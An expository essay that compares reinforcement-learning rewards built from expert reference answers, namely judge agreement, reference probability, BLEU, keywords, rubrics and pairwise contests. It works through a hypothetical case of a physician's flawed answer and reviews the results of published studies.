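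Suppose a physician writes a 40-word reference answer about a patient with failing kidneys. Its four points, each ten words long, are the likely diagnosis, a blood test to order, a change of diet and a drug to prescribe. The first three are correct, but she prescribes drug A when such patients need drug B. The model makes the same three correct points, prescribes drug B, and adds a ten-word warning to avoid a common painkiller.

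Developers have at least five ways to use her reference in a reward. The correction and the warning can earn quite different rewards under each, so it helps to score them separately and together, and to compare those scores with the score of an exact copy of the reference.

### Rewards for agreeing with the reference

Su and colleagues' judge, which compares the last line $y^T$ of the policy's answer with the reference $a$ for question $x$, gives either a verdict of 1 or 0 or the probability behind it. If it divides all its probability between the two verdicts, this softer reward is simply

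$$r = \pi_{\text{judge}}(1 \mid x, a, y^T)$$

so an answer that the judge considers 30% likely to match earns 0.3.

If the last line names the drug, a copy of the physician's answer gets a reward of 1 and the corrected answer gets 0 or close to 0. The warning doesn't affect the reward as long as it comes before the last line. If the last line is about diet instead, the correction doesn't lower the reward, but a dangerous mistake about the drug wouldn't lower it either.

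Su and colleagues compared two large models as judges, and the two models' verdicts agreed almost perfectly. That makes the reward consistent, but the judges had to check whether an answer matched the reference, so a reliable judge would reject the correction, drug B, every time.

Zhou and colleagues do without a judge. The policy writes its reasoning $z$, the software puts the reference $y^*$ where the policy's own answer would go, and the reward is the probability that the policy gives to the reference at that point. They derive this from right-or-wrong scoring. If only one exact answer counts as correct, the average reward over all the answers $y$ that the policy might write after its reasoning is

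$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbb{1}[y = y^*] = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

The two rewards are therefore the same on average, but using the probability removes the randomness of sampling. The probability reward penalizes a better answer just as much, because any probability the policy gives to drug B is probability it cannot give to the reference.

Even when the policy never writes the reference answer in its samples, the probability reward, unlike right-or-wrong scoring, gives more reward to reasoning that makes the reference slightly more likely. It might therefore draw out stored knowledge that ordinary sampling misses. For the same reason, it could pull the policy toward an expert's mistake that the policy would never have made on its own.

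The probability of a long answer as a whole is tiny. If the policy gives each of 40 words a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00013. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) therefore averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. In the paper's example, raising one of three token probabilities from 0.01 to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. *RLPR* also subtracts the average that the policy gives the reference without any reasoning, and counts a negative result as zero.

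If we treat each word in the physician's case as one token and leave out the subtraction, reasoning that leads to drug A might give every word of her answer a probability of 0.8. Reasoning that leads to drug B might lower the probability of the word "A" to 0.02, and the average would fall from 0.80 to 0.78. The warning adds nothing to the reward, because the software removes the answer that contains it before computing the reward. But Yu and colleagues' training reinforces the whole response, including the removed answer, so the warning can become more common if it accompanies well-rewarded reasoning.

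### Rewards for shared words and shared points

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, reward an answer for using the same words as the reference. They use BLEU, a measure from machine translation:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the answer's $n$-word sequences that also appear in the reference, and the weights $w_n$ are normally a quarter each. $\text{BP}$ penalizes answers shorter than the reference.

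Changing one word in the middle of the physician's sentence also changes two word pairs, three triples and four four-word sequences, so BLEU falls from 1 to 0.93. Adding the warning to an exact copy lowers the score much more, to 0.79, because ten words with no counterpart in the reference reduce every $p_n$. With both changes, the score is 0.74.

Real answers rarely follow a reference so closely. In the paper's example about world population, the better of two answers scored 0.18 and the worse 0.10. When scores are this low, ordinary differences in phrasing would usually affect them more than a single drug name. BLEU penalizes the correction only weakly, but for the same reason it would hardly penalize a model that prescribed the wrong drug when the physician had prescribed the right one.

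BLEU is still a better guide to quality than this suggests. Chang and colleagues tested it on 889 pairs of chatbot answers that people had compared, using five references for each question, all written by language models. People preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score in 74.2% of pairs. They preferred the longer answer in 65.1% of pairs, and the answer scored higher by a large reward model trained on human preferences in 77.6%. When the only reference came from a very small model, BLEU agreed with people in 60.9% of pairs, less often than length did.

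Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, reward only selected words. A language model lists the $M$ key points a good answer should cover and picks a few keywords for each from the reference. The content reward is

$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\text{len}\big(\text{LCS}(K^m_{\text{ref}}, K^m_{\text{ans}})\big)}{\max\big(\text{len}(K^m_{\text{ref}}), \text{len}(K^m_{\text{ans}})\big)}$$

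where $K^m_{\text{ref}}$ and $K^m_{\text{ans}}$ are the keywords for point $m$ in the order in which they appear in the reference and in the answer, and $\text{LCS}$ is the longest sequence the two have in common. Small programs that check properties such as length and formatting supply a style score, which counts as much as the content.

If "drug A" is the keyword for the physician's fourth point, the correction lowers the content reward from 1 to 0.75. The warning leaves that reward unchanged, although a check on length might lower the style score. Keyword matching can also err in the model's favour, since an answer with the phrase "drug B, not drug A" contains the keyword and gets full marks.

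A checklist can take account of meaning. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, have a language model turn each question and its reference into 7 to 20 criteria, which they call a rubric. A judge then decides whether the answer meets each criterion. In one version, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. (In another version, the judge reads the whole list and gives a single mark from 1 to 10.)

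If the checklist makes the drug essential and the physician's other three points important, the corrected answer earns 2.1 out of 3.1, or 0.68. The checklist penalizes the correction more than keyword matching does, because it gives the most weight to the most important point, which is the one the physician got wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference recommends about 150 milliequivalents, and the checklist makes that figure essential. A specialist who gave a different amount for good reasons would lose that credit.

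Checklists can also include things that the expert left out. The reference for one chemistry question was a single sentence saying that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The checklist had seven criteria, including an explanation based on the polarity of the two solvents. Gunjal and colleagues tell the model that writes the checklist that the reference may not be exhaustive. If that model has learned about the painkiller and adds an optional criterion for it, the score for a copy of the physician's answer falls to 0.91, while the same answer with the warning scores 1.

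### A reward for beating the reference

All the rewards so far measure how well an answer reproduces the reference or meets criteria taken from it. In *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025), a judge model instead compares the policy's answer with the reference. The reward is 1 if the policy's answer is better, 0.5 if the two are equally good and 0 if it is worse. An exact copy should get 0.5, so the policy has to improve on the reference to get more.

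The corrected answer beats the reference if the judge knows which drug such patients need, but loses if the judge shares the physician's mistaken belief. An answer that only adds the warning to the reference would probably win with either judge. In this comparison, the judge rather than the reference decides what counts as true, so the policy may learn the judge's mistakes.

Lei and colleagues' judge agreed with human judges 75% of the time. Such judges tend to favour whichever text comes first, so the researchers always put the policy's answer second to make it harder for that answer to win.

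The table gives the rewards for the physician's case, assuming that the judge of agreement reads a last line naming the drug and that a mistaken judge in the contest gives the choice of drug more weight than the warning.

| Reward | Exact copy | Drug corrected | Warning added | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge of agreement | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average probability of the reference | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
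| Word overlap (BLEU) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Keywords, content only | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Checklist taken only from the reference | 1 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Checklist that also includes the warning | 0.91 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Contest, judge knows the right drug | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contest, judge shares the mistake | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, so a small penalty can have as much effect as a large one. If the answers in a group differ only in the drug, those with drug A get the same advantage whether their reward is higher by 1 or by 0.02. In the contest with a well-informed judge, the answers with drug B get the positive advantage instead.

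When the answers also differ in other ways, those differences can easily obscure a difference of 0.02 in the reward. Yu and colleagues leave out questions on which the rewards vary little, so the policy might not train on such a question at all. In practice, the policy probably learns an expert's one-word mistake more slowly from an averaged probability or BLEU than from a strict judge of agreement.

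### The cost of a single reference

Even a reference without mistakes is only one of many good ways to answer. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, argue that methods like Yu and colleagues' fit the policy too closely to the reference's wording, which does particular harm in writing tasks. They add a bonus based on

$$\Delta r = \max\big(r(y^*) - r(y),\, 0\big)$$

where $r(y^*)$ is the average probability that the policy gives the reference's tokens after its reasoning, and $r(y)$ is the average for its own answer. The policy receives the bonus only if $\Delta r$ is at most a tenth of $r(y^*)$. The researchers reason that if the policy finds both answers similarly probable, they are likely to mean the same thing, so it can safely explore the different wording.

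This bonus rewards rewording the reference answer but not correcting it, so it would not help in the case of the physician's patient. Once the policy's reasoning has led to drug B, it will normally assign that answer a higher probability than hers, which makes $\Delta r$ zero.

Huang and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 51.3 on six reasoning tests, compared with 50.0 for Yu and colleagues' model. On seven other tests, which covered logic, programming and writing, the averages were 46.5 and 37.0. The bonus does not account for most of the second difference. On three of those seven tests, Huang and colleagues' model averaged 62.6 when trained with the bonus and 59.2 without it. Yu and colleagues' model averaged only 52.8 on the same three, so something else in the training or testing must explain the remaining gap of about 6 points.

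The paper's most dramatic result is also its least trustworthy, because it seems to rest on a copying error. A Llama model's score on a writing test apparently fell from 66.3 to 53.5 after training with Yu and colleagues' reward, then rose to 71.6 with the bonus. But five of the untrained Llama's seven scores, including the 66.3, are identical to those of a quite different Qwen model in the same table, so the fall may not have happened.

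Reworded references give better evidence. Huang and colleagues had a language model rephrase the reference answers and checked 2,000 of the results by hand. During training, the policy with the bonus gave these versions higher probabilities than the policy without it. Rewarding a single reference seems to narrow how a policy expresses itself, and a small change to the reward can undo some of that narrowing.

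### The rewards in practice

Jiang and colleagues compared most of these rewards in one experiment. They trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 10,000 open-ended requests, using references from GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the average score on five instruction-following tests.

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Random rewards | 11.0 | 12.6 |
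| Fine-tuning on the references | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Average probability of the reference | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Checklist | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Reward model trained on preferences, no reference | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Keywords and style | 31.1 | 39.8 |

Random rewards barely helped in open-ended writing, although they had greatly improved a Qwen model's mathematics in Shao and colleagues' experiments. Most of the gain in writing therefore depended on what the reward measured. But reinforcement learning did only slightly better than fine-tuning on the references, or did worse, with every reward except the one based on keywords and style, which the researchers had designed themselves. Some of that reward's lead may come from rewarding formatting and length directly.

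Chang and colleagues got much better results with BLEU. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 44.6 on four tests, compared with 40.0 after fine-tuning and 45.9 with a reward model. They trained on the 5,000 requests, mostly writing tasks, for which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. Jiang and colleagues picked requests at random, and this difference may explain part of the conflict. People wrote just under half of the references in the larger pool from which Chang and colleagues chose.

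Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment comes closest to training on experts' free-form answers. They used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Most of the conversations also have a reference answer that clinicians approved. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training | Score on HealthBench (%) |
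|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the experts' answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's mark from 1 to 10, no reference | 23.9 |
| Judge's mark from 1 to 10, compared with the reference | 31.7 |
| Checklist written by a model without the reference | 32.0 |
| Checklist written by a model from the reference | 35.9 |
| Checklist written by physicians | 34.8 |

The experts' answers were far more useful as a standard for scoring than as text to copy. Access to a reference raised the checklist's result by 3.9 points, so the experts' answers also added something the models didn't supply by themselves. The paper describes the weakest checklist method as significantly better than marking against the reference, but the difference is only 0.3 points. Two runs with checklists from the same model and references scored 35.9 and 37.2, so a gap of 0.3 means little.

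Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, so this test measures more than agreement with the reference answers. A mistaken belief common among physicians could still appear in both the criteria and the answers.

Gunjal and colleagues also tested whether checklists help a judge choose the better of two answers. Each of about 3,000 pairs contained a clinician-approved answer and a version of it that a language model had deliberately made worse. The checklists helped, especially for small judges. But the clinician-approved answer was the right choice in every pair, so the test cannot show whether a judge with a checklist would recognize an answer that is better than the clinician-approved one.

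### References that are too weak or too strong

In a contest, the quality of the reference determines how often the policy can win. Lei and colleagues trained a Qwen model to write long texts by comparing its texts with references of different quality, then measured the results on a writing test.

| Reference to beat | Score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| The model's own earlier answer | 86.80 |
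| An answer by Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| An answer by DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| The best available answer to each request | 82.51 |

Training against the strongest references made the model worse. It rarely beat them early in training, and a model that almost always loses gets little information about how to improve its answers.

Weak references have the opposite problem. Once the policy beats them every time, all its answers earn 1, so the reward gives no signal for further improvement. Lei and colleagues report that this halted progress, but the effect on their results was small. The model whose only references were its own earlier answers finished 0.18 points below the best result, which is within the variation between repeated evaluations.

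The model could not learn anything new about writing from its own earlier answers, so the 3-point gain must have come from the judge's choices between texts the model could already write, as the elicitation view would predict. The result also suggests that an expert's reference in such a contest mainly sets the difficulty, and that the judge determines what the policy learns.

Lei and colleagues address this by starting with an easy reference and replacing it with a harder one whenever the policy's answer beats it. Over three writing tests, the model trained this way averaged 84.49, compared with 83.41 when the references came in no particular order. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from 84.04 to 87.29, passing GPT-4o, which wrote some of its references and scored 85.60. Fine-tuning the same Llama model on the references instead left it at 84.07.

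So a policy can outperform at least one of its reference authors when the reward favors doing so. These authors were language models, however, and so were the judges that scored the answers. Such scores also depend heavily on how researchers obtain them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R²-Write*, used the same contest in their own training and tested Lei and colleagues' Qwen model for comparison. It scored 78.20 on a writing test where Lei and colleagues had reported 87.23.

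Lei and colleagues also chose the training requests where the best reference beat the policy's own answer by the most. This makes training efficient, but it leaves out the requests where the policy already did better than the reference, which are the cases where a contest and a reward for matching would pull the policy in opposite directions.

### Model answers beside human ones

A trained model can write answers that people prefer to human references. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. Human judges preferred its summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022). Its summaries of news articles, which it had not trained on, were nearly as good as the human references.

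In that experiment, people compared pairs of summaries, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the policy learned to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. The researchers also tried rewarding overlap with the reference summaries, measured by ROUGE, which is similar to BLEU, but people judged the resulting summaries to be worse. For summaries, at least, a reward that could score a summary above the reference produced better writing than a reward for matching it.

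The Reddit references were also a fairly low standard, since ordinary users presumably wrote them, not professional editors. The summaries people prefer are also not necessarily more accurate.

In translation, the references come closer to professional work. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) compared strong translation systems with the reference translations in a standard test set and found that the systems sometimes scored higher on average. In one example, the reference left out part of the original sentence that the systems had translated. A reward for matching that reference would have penalized the more complete translation, just as BLEU penalizes the warning about the painkiller. But the scores came from two automatic evaluators that judge a translation without a reference, not from blind comparisons by people.

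In medicine, Gunjal and colleagues had clinician-approved answers to 4,203 of the HealthBench conversations, and physician-written criteria that could grade any answer. But they used the criteria to grade only the models' answers, so the policy's score of 35.9% could be well below what the clinicians' answers would earn, or above it.

None of these studies trained a policy on experts' free-form references and then compared its answers, blind, with the same experts' answers to new questions. Lei and colleagues compared a policy with its reference authors, but those authors were models. Stiennon and colleagues compared a policy with human writers, but rewarded it based on people's preferences rather than for matching those writers' summaries. These experiments therefore don't show whether training a model to match experts' free-form answers can take it past those experts, even with rewards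 that leave room for a better answer.
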